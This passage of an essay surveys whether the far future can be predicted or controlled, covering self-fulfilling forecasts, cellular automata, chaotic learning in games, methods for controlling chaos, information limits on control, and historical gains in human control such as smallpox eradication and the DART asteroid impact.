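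Wolpert points out that the limits set by these theorems are often irrelevant in practice, because we rarely want a device that can answer every question. For any single quantity, there is a possible device that infers it. The proofs do not rule out forecasting the population in the year 3000, for example, unless the population depends on the forecast in the way the lamp does. The theorem about two devices is more of a problem for competing agents, because each wants to know what the other has concluded.

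### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social forecasts often affect the outcomes they predict. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, contrasts the weather, which does not respond to forecasts, with markets and elections, which do. A forecast of a shortage can cause one by making people hoard. A forecast that a road will be jammed can keep enough drivers at home that the road stays clear.

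A forecaster can take such reactions into account by looking for a forecast that will be true once people have reacted to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, separately, in a paper on election forecasts. Philosophers had argued that it was impossible because the forecaster would have to revise the forecast to allow for people's reaction, then revise it again to allow for their reaction to the revision, and so on for ever.

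Suppose a candidate would win 59 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Her supporters are less likely to vote if they think she is safe, so each percentage point above 50 in the published forecast costs her half a point. If the forecast is p, then for any p of at least 50 her actual share will be

f(p) = 59 − 0.5(p − 50).

A candidate might get 59 percent of the vote if no forecast were published, but lose half a point for each point a forecast puts her above 50 percent. If a newspaper forecasts 59 percent, she gets 54.5. If it allows for this effect and forecasts 54.5, she gets 56.75. But if it forecasts 56, she loses three points and gets 56. This forecast comes true even though people changed their votes because of it.

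A forecast like this exists whenever the reaction is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. A vote share lies between 0 and 100 percent, so the result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. Because the result never jumps, it must equal the newspaper's forecast at some point as the forecast rises from 0 to 100. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

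No forecast that the lamp reacts to can be right, because its reaction jumps instead of changing gradually. Voters could behave the same way. If the candidate gets 56 percent of the vote after any forecast of 50 percent or less, but only 46 percent after any higher forecast, no forecast the newspaper prints will be right. Large groups usually react more smoothly, because different people change their minds at different points. A government with one decision to make, or a single rival determined to prove the forecaster wrong, may behave much more like the lamp.

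The reply also assumes that the forecaster knows f, the way people will react. Pollsters might estimate it from past elections, but nobody can estimate how people will react to a forecast 500 years from now. Even when f is known, several different forecasts may each come true if people believe them. A bank survives if its depositors expect it to and leave their money in it, but fails if they expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A forecaster whom everyone believed could make either forecast come true, and would then be choosing the outcome as well as predicting it.

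Wolpert agrees with this reply on the narrow point that a prediction can allow for the effects of someone learning it. He says that adaptive control theory, which engineers use to design controllers that adjust as they learn, refutes an older claim that this is impossible. So people are not unpredictable merely because they react to forecasts.

### Processes without shortcuts

A forecaster may know a system's rules and starting state exactly and still have no quick way to work out its future. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its outcome. Finding its state after a million steps takes a million steps of calculation or an equivalent amount of work. Wolfram suggested that such processes are common in nature and explain why complex systems are so hard to model.

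If a society were irreducible, a forecaster could predict its exact future only by simulating it faster than it happens. This might be possible for a small part of the world, but not for all of it. Wolpert's earlier *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* argues that the universe cannot contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe does.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. Some rules quickly lead to patterns that stop changing or repeat, but others produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 is known to be irreducible, because with the right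 starting row it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether coarse-graining makes these systems predictable. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, assigned each block a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that would correctly describe how the blocks change. A rule counted as correct only if running the original system and then reducing it to blocks gave exactly the same result as reducing the starting row to blocks and then running the simpler rule.

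Rule 146 passes this test, although its patterns look random. If we divide the row into blocks of three cells, call a block black only if all three cells are black, and look at the row every third step, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a block stays black only if both of its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink from both ends until they disappear. If nine blocks in a row start out black, with white blocks on either side, a forecaster can tell, without calculating what any individual cell does, that none of them will be black after 15 steps of the original system.

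Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simpler description for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They found none for the other 16, but did not know whether this was because none exists or because they lacked the computing power to search larger blocks. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the probability of finding such a description approaches one as the blocks get larger.

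This weakens the argument from irreducibility, but less than one might infer from the number 240. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the fully predictable description they found for it is trivial. The pattern white, black, white, black, white can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it afterwards. If the observer records only whether each block of five cells shows this pattern, the answer is no at every later step. This forecast of an irreducible system is correct for all time, but not very useful. Forecasts about human history can also be correct but unhelpful. For example, we can easily predict that people will still disagree in a thousand years, but that does not help anyone decide what to do.

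Cellular automata also have fixed rules, which societies lack, so we cannot assume that some average of human affairs will become predictable at a large enough scale. But nobody has shown that societies are irreducible. *The Structure of Opacity* notes that the mathematical results are about worst cases, and that the irreducibility of any particular natural system is expected rather than proven. The paper offers chess as evidence that shortcuts can be hard to find even in a world with simple rules. A DeepMind program that plays without looking ahead learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The program reached grandmaster level at fast games but remained weaker than Stockfish, and the paper concludes that there may be no compact substitute for searching through the moves. However, the same result shows that a very good approximate shortcut exists, and an approximate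 forecast would be enough for most purposes.

### Rivals who learn

Learning can make behaviour unpredictable even when people follow simple rules and do not respond to forecasts. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who repeatedly play a game in which each has 50 possible moves. They randomly assigned each player a payoff for every combination of moves, so that their results would apply to typical games rather than specially chosen ones.

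Each player gives every move a score. After each round, Alice updates the score Q of move i by the rule

new Q_i = (1 − α) × old Q_i + (average payoff of move i against Bob's current strategy).

She then plays move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQ_i), so she tends to choose moves that have done well. Bob does the same. α measures how quickly they forget. If α is 0.01, a payoff loses half its weight after about 69 rounds, and if α is 0, they give every past round equal weight. β measures how strongly they favour the moves with the highest scores. Experimental economists have found that rules like these describe fairly well how people learn to play games. The updating involves no randomness, so any irregularity comes from the learning.

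In some games the players' strategies settled down, while in others they cycled or varied chaotically. The outcome depended largely on how opposed the players' interests were and how long their memories were. Strategies usually settled down if one player's gain was the other's loss and both forgot quickly, but usually kept changing if the payoffs were unrelated and both had long memories. Galla and Farmer could not explain why the most complicated chaos occurred when interests were moderately opposed and memories were long. In the most complicated example they show, a move could be very likely for a short time and then almost never used, with a probability as low as 10^(−72).

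Players in a chaotic game are harder to predict when many quantities vary independently. If only a few do, an observer can look for similar situations in the past and see what happened next. In Galla and Farmer's most complicated games, so many quantities vary at once that an observer would almost never find a close match, even in a very long record. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on past experience, but they tested only one kind of learning.

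Other models suggest that the result does not depend on having 50 moves or two players. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that learning may be chaotic even when each player has only two moves, although this chaos involves few quantities and should be easier to predict. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the analysis to games with more than two players. Its method can calculate where learning stops being stable, but not whether it then becomes cyclic or chaotic.

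Galla and Farmer compared their values of α and β with estimates from laboratory experiments, and found that many of people's decisions could fall near or inside the chaotic range. Most of those experiments used games with few moves, though. Galla and Farmer think financial markets are a better candidate for chaos, because investors can choose among thousands of assets and take years to learn. In their simulations, the players' payoffs changed little for long periods and then fluctuated violently, much as market prices do.

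These models give little reason to expect highly capable rivals to work out the best strategy and stick to it. In Galla and Farmer's simulations, a long memory made play less stable. Faster learning can have the same effect. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example in which half of a population learns three times as fast as the other half. The population settles down if everyone learns slowly, but its behaviour becomes unstable or chaotic if both groups speed up by the same factor.

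People who reason about their opponents do not necessarily reach a stable outcome either. Economists have argued that such reasoning gets them there sooner. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) tested this with a game similar to rock-paper-scissors, which rewarded players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The players reasoned about two steps ahead and learned to go half a step further with each session. The groups went round in stable cycles instead of settling down. An outside observer could have predicted these cycles quite well, so behaviour that does not settle can still be predictable.

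None of these experiments involved agents much more capable than people. Galla and Farmer's players only respond to past payoffs. They cannot plan, negotiate or sign a treaty, but highly capable rivals might do all of these, and might agree to change the game itself if they found constant instability harmful. If they kept competing, greater intelligence would not necessarily make their behaviour easier to predict, since each would be adapting to an opponent that was also becoming more intelligent. A single ruling agency would not face this problem because it would have no rivals.

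## The view that control does not need long-range prediction

Defenders of control argue that an agent can bring a system to a chosen state in the far future without predicting its path, as long as the agent can keep correcting it. The physicist Freeman Dyson attributed a short statement of this view to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." These are probably not von Neumann's words. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces them to Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions* and notes that Dyson was summarising a talk he had heard in Princeton around 1950. Dyson later presented the remark as a direct quotation, with different wording: "Stable regions we can predict. Unstable regions we can control."

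Both versions depend on one listener's memory, but there is other evidence that von Neumann hoped to control the weather. According to AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes*, he called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton at the end of 1945, and they agreed that it might be possible to change the weather deliberately. They thought doing so could matter in the next war, for example by causing a drought that ruined Soviet harvests. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) reports that when he applied for money to run forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, he also listed weather modification as a possible result.

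In Dyson's account, von Neumann expected computers to find the places where the atmosphere was unstable. Aircraft with smoke generators would warm or cool the air there, and could stop a hurricane before it formed. He thought this would be routine in the 1960s. Dyson said the plan failed because von Neumann did not know about chaos. A small push usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable motion to another equally unpredictable one. This is a good objection to a single push whose effects nobody can calculate, but it is much weaker against an agent who measures the system again after each push and uses the result to choose the next one.

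### Skill at pinball

Gwern made a similar objection to Heninger's pinball essay. Heninger had calculated that nobody can predict an untouched ball for more than about a dozen bounces, and inferred that there is a ceiling on any player's skill. Gwern replied that professionals keep the ball out of the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They can keep it in play for days, and usually stop because they are tired. Gwern also pointed out that Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion if the limit had been 120 bounces or 1,200, so the calculation cannot support it.

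According to Gwern, speed, accurate prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor a between one correction and the next. The agent measures the deviation with an error of at most m, works out how large it is about to become, and cancels that amount. Meanwhile, outside disturbances add at most w. The deviation that remains is never more than

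am + w.

This limit is the same after the thousandth correction as after the first, because each new measurement replaces the old one, so errors do not accumulate. If deviations double every second and the agent corrects them every ten seconds, a is 1,024. If the agent corrects them ten times a second, a is only about 1.07, and much cruder measurements are enough.

Gwern's main example is the tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. The plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. Some systems can even be controlled without measuring them. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

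Gwern also argues, less convincingly, that if a system is extremely sensitive where it crosses from one attractor to another, it must be insensitive elsewhere, so an agent can watch for the crossings and keep away from them. This is true of many systems, but not of all chaotic ones. The doubling map, for example, doubles every error whatever the current number is, so an agent trying to control it has no insensitive region to use.

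Gwern also thinks Heninger defined the problem too narrowly. Someone who needed a high score could open the machine, move the ball with a magnet or pay a professional to play. Someone worried about hurricanes could try to disrupt them early or steer them later. They could also change tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people built houses on the coast. This last plan requires no control over the weather, but it does require people to respond to the new rules roughly as expected.

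The pinball example shows that an agent can act skilfully over periods much longer than it can predict. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because designers give pinball machines flippers and ramps that make skilful play possible, and nobody has designed history to be controllable.

### Holding a chaotic system on a chosen path

In their 1990 paper *Controlling Chaos*, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny adjustments can make chaotic motion regular. Their method works because a chaotic attractor usually contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. A periodic orbit is a motion that repeats exactly. A system that started precisely on one of these unstable orbits would stay there for ever, but the slightest deviation would grow and carry it away.

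One example is the population model from biology, which repeatedly replaces a number x with rx(1 − x). If r is 3.8, x varies chaotically between about 0.18 and 0.95. Suppose an agent wants to hold the population steady but can change r by no more than 0.02, about half of one percent.

1. The agent finds an unstable orbit. The simplest is a single number that the rule leaves unchanged, x* = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7368.
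2. It works out how the system behaves nearby. A small deviation d from x* becomes −1.8d at the next step, so it grows and changes sign. Raising r by a small amount p adds about 0.194p to the next value.
3. It waits. Since the motion is chaotic, the population eventually comes close to x* without any help.
4. When the population is close enough, the agent chooses p so that the two effects cancel. This requires

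0.194p = 1.8d, or p ≈ 9.3d.

5. It measures the population again at the next step and repeats the correction.

For example, if the population reaches 0.738, it is about 0.0012 too high. Without a correction, it would be about 0.0021 too low at the next step and would soon be far from the target. If the agent raises r to 3.8108 for one step, the next value is within about 0.00001 of the target. The required change in r then becomes very small, and without noise it shrinks almost to zero.

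Because the agent can change r by at most 0.02, it can start only when the population is within about 0.002 of x*. If the population's values were spread evenly over their range, the agent would wait about 180 steps on average. Halving the limit would roughly double the wait. The method is similar in systems with several variables, but the agent needs to correct deviations only in the directions in which they grow, because deviations in other directions shrink by themselves.

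Ott, Grebogi and Yorke did not assume that the agent knows the system's equations, since it can estimate the orbit and the effect of each nudge from past measurements. They also considered noise, which occasionally pushes the system so far from the orbit that the agent must wait for it to return.

This answers Dyson's objection, at least for simple systems, because small adjustments can replace an unpredictable motion with a predictable one, provided the system already has a suitable orbit. In the example, adjustments of 0.02 could never hold the population at 0.5, because the rule moves it from there to about 0.95. However, an agent can use the same small adjustments to hold the system on any of many orbits. A non-chaotic system would usually have far fewer motions to choose from, and a small adjustment would change its behaviour only slightly.

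### Steering towards a target

The slowest step in this method is waiting for the system to come near the orbit. In *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets*, published later in 1990, Troy Shinbrot and the same three researchers showed how to shorten the wait. Because a chaotic system magnifies small changes, an agent can choose a small change that will grow into the large one it wants.

Suppose an agent wants the doubling map to come within a millionth of a particular number. Without intervention, this would take about half a million steps on average. If the agent can move the starting number by up to 1/1,024, it needs ten steps, because ten doublings multiply the nudge by 1,024 and so the right nudge can send the number anywhere in the range. If the agent can move it by up to about a millionth, it needs twenty steps. In general, an agent that can nudge the number by up to s can reach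 any target in about log2(1/s) steps.

The agent still has to predict to some extent. To land within a millionth of the target after ten steps, it must know the starting number and set the nudge to about one part in a billion. For twenty steps, it would need about one part in a trillion. Targeting therefore works only within the prediction horizon. The agent needs less precision if it starts with a rough nudge, then measures and nudges again as the number approaches the target, though each later nudge has less time to grow.

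ThatsMaths suggests that the right nudges to the atmosphere might prevent or cause a particular weather event. Researchers have begun to test in simulations whether anyone could find and deliver such nudges.

### How much the controller has to know

An agent that corrects a system needs a steady supply of new information. Engineers have worked out the minimum amount. Suppose the agent knows that the state of the system lies somewhere in an interval of width W, and that the system stretches every interval by a factor a at each step. One step later, the interval is aW wide. If a sensor now sends R bits, it can tell the agent which of 2^R equal pieces of the interval the state is in, so the remaining uncertainty is

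aW / 2^R.

The uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than a, which means that R must be greater than log2 a.

The data-rate theorem extends this to linear systems with many variables, in which deviations grow or shrink by fixed factors in different directions. The agent can keep such a system under control only if the information it receives at each step satisfies

R > log2 |a_1| + log2 |a_2| + …,

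where the sum includes only the factors larger than 1. Garcia, Kawan and Yüksel (2021), in *Ergodicity of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, give the example of a system with two variables, one of which doubles at each step while the other halves. An earlier formula for nonlinear systems multiplies the two factors together, gets 1, and so implies that the agent might need no information at all. They prove a sharper result that leaves out the shrinking variable, which gives the correct answer of one bit per step.

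The doubling map also stretches small errors by a factor of 2 at each step, so an agent needs at least log2 2, or one bit, of information per step to hold it near a chosen orbit. With exactly one bit, the agent's uncertainty would stay the same without noise, but any noise gradually adds to it, so in practice the agent needs slightly more.

A forecaster needs about a thousand bits at the start to predict the doubling map a thousand steps ahead. An agent controlling the map for a thousand steps also needs about a thousand bits, but receives them one at a time. Each bit describes a difference that has already grown large enough to measure, so control can continue long after the original forecast has become useless.

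In some chaotic systems, the required information rate is very low. Errors in the orbits of the inner planets grow so slowly that the rate is only about one bit every 3.5 million years for each unstable direction. An agent who wanted to keep the planets on chosen orbits could easily collect this much information, but moving the planets would be much harder. A system with a million unstable directions, where errors in each double every second, would require more than a million bits per second.

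The agent also needs less information if its goal is less exact. Kawan (2020, *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*) considers an agent that only wants to keep a chaotic system inside a given region. An agent that receives n bits can distinguish at most 2^n situations, so it can choose between at most 2^n responses. For a large class of chaotic sets, Kawan proves that the information needed is at least the part of the system's instability that carries it out of the region.

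If the aim is to keep the doubling map between 0 and 1, the agent needs no information, because the map never leaves that range. Keeping it out of the top quarter of the range is harder. Numbers in that quarter begin with the binary digits 11, so the map avoids it only if the starting number never has two 1s in a row. The number of possible strings without two 1s in a row grows by a factor of about 1.618 for each extra digit, while the number of all strings doubles. The same reasoning then gives a minimum of

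log2 2 − log2 1.618 ≈ 0.31 bits per step,

as long as the nudges are small. (Kawan's theorem applies to reversible systems, which the doubling map is not, so this is an illustration of the idea and not an application of the theorem.) An agent who only wants to avoid a disaster may therefore need much less information than one who wants to maintain an exact state. Kawan shows that the minimum is achievable in two extreme cases but leaves the cases between them open.

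Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a more general bound in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). It measures uncertainty in bits, so that a system with four equally likely states has two bits of uncertainty. Let D_blind be the largest reduction in uncertainty that an agent could achieve without observing the system, and let I be the information its observations provide about the state. The reduction D that it can achieve with those observations satisfies

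D ≤ D_blind + I.

So each bit of observation can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes in a row, and the agent can only rearrange the boxes. If the agent does not look, the ball is still equally likely to be in any position after it rearranges them. If it learns whether the ball is in the left or right pair, it can always put that pair on the left, which removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about the ball's position. It needs two bits of observation to get the ball into the first position every time.

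An agent can sometimes reduce uncertainty without observing anything, for example by putting the ball in a bowl, where it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. D_blind accounts for this. The bound also doesn't show whether the agent can use what it learns, since someone might know exactly where a hurricane is and still have no way to move it.

### Corrections smaller than the noise

*Partial control of chaos* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2018) reviews a method that can work even when the agent pushes the system less hard than the disturbances do. The method lets the system remain chaotic and only prevents it from reaching some undesirable state.

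This method gives the agent several acceptable places to go. Suppose a number x changes to 2 − 3|x| at each step, where |x| is the size of x without its sign. If x leaves the range from −1 to 1, it falls towards minus infinity. Noise also moves x up or down by as much as 1 at each step. An agent can still keep x in the range forever with corrections of at most 2/3. It starts x at 2/3 or −2/3, and the rule moves either one to 0. The noise then moves x somewhere between −1 and 1. Every point in that range is within 2/3 of either 2/3 or −2/3, so the agent moves x to the nearer one and the process repeats. The agent never has to reverse the noise completely, because either point is acceptable.

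In more complicated systems, the acceptable points form what Capeáns and colleagues call a safe set. A computer finds it by starting with every point in the permitted region. It then removes each point from which a disturbance could take the system too far for the largest permitted correction to bring it back to a remaining point. Removing these points may make others unsafe, so the computer repeats this step until it finds no more to remove. If the permitted correction is too small, no points are left and the method fails.

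They applied this to Lorenz's model of convection, with settings at which the chaos is only temporary. Without control, the fluid turns irregularly for a while and then settles into steady rotation in one direction or the other. The aim was to keep the motion chaotic forever. The agent corrected the system each time one of the three variables peaked in one version, each time the path crossed a certain plane in another, and at fixed intervals in a third. They also tried the method on a model of a food chain in which the predators eventually die out. The agent intervened each time the predator population reached a low point, as a conservationist might by adding or removing a few animals.

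| Model and time of correction | Outcome to avoid | Largest disturbance | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, at each peak of one variable | Steady rotation | 0.080 | 0.055 |
| Lorenz, at each crossing of a plane | Steady rotation | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Lorenz, every 1.2 units of time | Steady rotation | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Food chain, at each low point | Extinction of the predators | 0.0114 | 0.0076 |

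The figures are in each model's own units. In every case, the largest correction was about two-thirds of the largest disturbance. The method also worked in the Lorenz model with the same limits and 1.8 time units between corrections. But Capeáns and colleagues warn that longer gaps usually require larger corrections, because the effects of disturbances grow exponentially.

The food-chain model is the closest of these to the questions people ask about the long run. The agent cannot predict how many predators there will be after a thousand corrections, but it can be sure that some will remain. This guarantee holds only if the disturbances, which here include errors in the model, stay below a known limit. A single larger shock could drive the predators to extinction. For a civilisation, rare and extreme shocks are among the main dangers, and nobody knows how large they could be.

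An agent can also wait for a warning sign and intervene only then. Farazmand and Sapsis (2019), in *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow*, tested this in a two-dimensional simulation of a turbulent fluid. The fluid occasionally had sudden bursts in which it lost energy much faster than usual. They had found that before each burst, energy moved from one large-scale pattern in the flow to a particular smaller one. A weakening of the large pattern therefore gave warning of a burst about two turns of a typical eddy in advance. This method gave false alarms in 0.85 percent of cases and missed bursts in 0.26 percent.

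Their controller damped the smaller pattern when a burst became likely and did nothing the rest of the time. It eliminated the extreme bursts at all four levels of turbulence they tested and hardly changed the ordinary fluctuations, even though they didn't know what triggers the energy transfer. The controller didn't need long-range prediction, but it did need a reliable short-range forecast. When they made it respond to the smaller pattern instead of the larger one, it prevented only some of the bursts. They also thought present methods could not control extreme events confined to one part of a fluid, because a controller would have to track where each one was forming.

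### How much a long forecast is worth

The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied the value of short and long forecasts in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), which Gwern cites. They argue that people often assume they have a great need to predict the distant future because it is so uncertain. Someone who can adjust their plans over time can often use a series of short forecasts instead of a long one.

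In their model, an agent tries to match its activity to a changing environment, but changing the activity is costly. A standard model of this type shows why distant forecasts may matter little. Let X_t be the agent's choice in period t and θ_t the choice that would suit the conditions best. In each period, the agent pays

(X_t − θ_t)² + α(X_t − X_(t−1))².

The first term is the cost of a poor match, and the second is the cost of changing, which is larger if α is larger. The agent's best choice is a weighted average of what it did last time and its forecasts of the best choice now and in every later period. Each further period into the future receives less weight by a constant factor μ. If the agent cares equally about all periods, μ is the number below 1 for which

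μ + 1/μ = 2 + 1/α.

If α is 1, μ is about 0.38, and a forecast ten periods ahead has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of current conditions. If change is penalized a hundred times more heavily, μ is about 0.90. A forecast ten periods ahead then has 37 percent of the weight of current conditions, but one a hundred periods ahead has less than a twenty-thousandth. The agent can ignore the distant future for now because it will have time to adjust as that future gets closer.

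Millner and Heyen conclude that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even if adjustment is costly, the long run is very uncertain and the agent cares a great deal about it. Long-range forecasts become more valuable as adjustment costs rise, and in the standard model their weight approaches that of short-range forecasts as the adjustment cost parameter α grows without limit.

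In the standard model, the agent can always reverse a choice if it is willing to use the resources. Farmers can change their crops from year to year, but nobody can bring back an extinct species or recall a self-replicating organism after its release. Before such a decision, a forecast of the distant consequences could be very valuable, because nobody can correct a mistake later. Many of the decisions that worry people most about the long run are irreversible, so the model's conclusion applies least well to them.

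### What a controller needs

An agent can use these methods only if it already has a goal. In the population example the goal was a particular number, and in the food chain it was to prevent extinction. People who want to control the far future may disagree about the goal, or may be unable to define it well enough to recognise a deviation. They also can't rely on feedback to discover that they chose the wrong goal, because feedback only corrects departures from it.

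The agent must also observe the system soon enough to act. If information about the doubling map arrives ten steps late, a measurement error has grown by a factor of 1,024 by the time the agent can respond. The agent has to forecast across the delay, so the delay must be shorter than its prediction horizon. Governments learn about some changes only years after they begin, when a small correction may no longer be enough.

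Even perfect information is of little use without actuators, the means by which an agent acts on a system. Suppose a deviation x doubles at each step, disturbances add up to 0.5, and the agent can push by at most 1. In the worst case, a deviation of x becomes

2x + 0.5 − 1 = 2x − 0.5.

If x is below 0.5, this is smaller than x and the agent can bring the system back, but above 0.5 the deviation may keep growing even if the agent pushes as hard as it can. Partial control avoids the need to overpower the noise only because the systems it applies to fold back on themselves, which puts several acceptable states within reach.

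One commenter on Heninger's essay argued that this limits what a superintelligence could do. An AI that had only read human texts would lack both precise measurements and direct means of acting, so it would be like someone playing pinball by telling another person when to press the flippers. Gwern accepted that some uncertainty is irreducible but replied that nobody knows where the limit lies in most fields, or whether it is low enough to matter. Go programs, for example, became far better than any human even though they couldn't always predict the winner midway through a game.

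Finally, the controller has to keep working. Suppose an agent keeps the number in the doubling map within a trillionth of a chosen orbit for a million steps and then stops. After about forty more steps, the number could be anywhere in the range. To control an unstable system for thousands of years, some person, institution or machine would have to keep observing and correcting it, with the same goal, for all that time. The exception is a system that the agent can move into an attractor lying entirely within the region it wants. Kawan shows that under suitable conditions the controller then needs no further information, because the system stays there by itself.

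## The view that growing knowledge and power bring the long run within reach

People know far more about the world, and have far more means of acting on it, than they did a few centuries ago. Optimists expect this growth to continue until it brings even the distant future within reach. Their main argument is historical:

1. Human control over the environment has grown for thousands of years.
2. It has grown because useful knowledge accumulates, so each generation starts from what earlier ones learned.
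3. Nothing we know shows that this growth is near its end.
4. Therefore our present inability to predict or control the far future is weak evidence about what later agents will be able to do.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argues for the second premise. He defines technology as any useful information that people can pass on, which includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. Technology helped the human population grow from about 5 million people 10,000 years ago to about 200 million by the year 1 and more than 8 billion today. For most of history, though, technology improved too slowly for anyone to notice.

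Bostrom also describes a problem with inferring the future from such a trend. If history moved in cycles, long periods of growth could each be followed by a decline that returned everything to where it started. Someone living in a growth period would see steady progress and might wrongly expect it to last. Bostrom rejects the idea that history has been repeating itself forever, because the universe had a beginning, but he still counts repeated collapse among humanity's possible futures.

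Some people also dispute the third premise. The journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* that the greatest discoveries may already be behind us, though in Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* he recalls giving a rave review to a book that says the quest for knowledge is infinite. The historical argument requires only enough further growth in knowledge to make today's limits a poor guide to future ones, not infinite growth.

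### Disasters, disease and energy

The international disaster database EM-DAT records about five million deaths from natural disasters in the 1920s and about half a million in the 2010s. World population nearly quadrupled in between, so the death rate fell by more than 95 percent. The early records are incomplete, and droughts followed by famine in China and the Soviet Union account for most of the deaths in the 1920s. People built stronger houses, issued warnings and moved food to where it was needed, though they still could not stop droughts or earthquakes.

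Deaths from infectious disease fell almost as steeply. Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999), in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States During the 20th Century*, found 797 deaths per 100,000 people in 1900 and 36 in 1980. Influenza caused a sharp peak in 1918, and the rate rose again after 1980, largely because of AIDS, reaching 63 in 1995.

Smallpox is the clearest case of lasting control. It killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus has no animal host, so the disease stayed away after countries stopped vaccinating. A world without smallpox is therefore an attractor, as long as nobody releases the virus. But two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold samples, and in 2018 Canadian researchers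 reported that they had assembled a related virus, horsepox, from synthetic DNA. Further advances in biology could make this success less secure.

Energy use is a rough measure of people's power to change their surroundings. According to estimates based on the work of the energy historian Vaclav Smil, annual use per person rose from roughly 6,000 kilowatt-hours in 1800, nearly all from wood and other plant matter, to more than 20,000 today. Because the population also grew about eightfold, total use is now about thirty times higher.

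These figures support the first premise well, but they measure protection against hazards and the use of resources, not anyone's ability to choose what a society will be like centuries later.

### Moving an asteroid

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes this as the first measurable change humans have made to an object in the solar system. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes, or nearly 5 percent. NASA had required a change of only 73 seconds to count the test as a success. ESA's *Glimpses of Hera's target asteroids inspire new science* places the change at the upper end of predictions, while IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) calls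 it much greater than predicted.

ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the two asteroids in November 2026 to examine the effects of the impact. Its mission manager, Ian Carnelli, recalled in Cooperativa's *La misión Hera presentó hallazgos sorprendentes del experimento DART de defensa planetaria* (2026) that the team first expected a crater 10 metres across. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) describes a later simulation, which suggested that Hera would find no crater because the impact had probably reshaped the whole asteroid. Hera found a stadium-sized crater stretching across the asteroid's entire width, while the other sides look much as they did before.

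Dimorphos kept the same face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards the Earth, until DART's impact set it tumbling chaotically. KSL's *New images reveal stadium-size crater left by humanity's first planetary defense test* (2026) quotes a member of the Hera team who compares it to a barrel thrown down the stairs. Scientists had considered this possible before Hera's launch, as Universe Today's *DART Did More Than Deter Dimorphos* reported. Hundreds of boulders surround the pair, and nobody knows yet whether DART knocked them loose. DART made the one change its designers wanted, although they were wrong about many of the details.

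A very small push can protect the Earth from an asteroid if it comes early enough. Suppose an asteroid is due to hit in ten years, and a spacecraft changes its speed by one centimetre per second. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so the change in speed alone shifts the asteroid by about 3,200 kilometres. But the push also changes how long each orbit takes, which roughly triples the shift, to about 9,500 kilometres. Since the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, that could be enough to make the asteroid miss.

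Planning such a push requires an accurate forecast ten years ahead. Astronomers can make one because errors in most asteroid orbits grow slowly over that time. According to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026), the asteroid Apophis will pass safely about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth on 13 April 2029. Asteroid deflection is therefore good evidence of what people can do with an orderly part of nature, but little evidence of what they can do with the weather or societies.

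### Whatever the laws of nature permit

David Deutsch, a British physicist known for his work on quantum computing, makes a much bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He says that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge".

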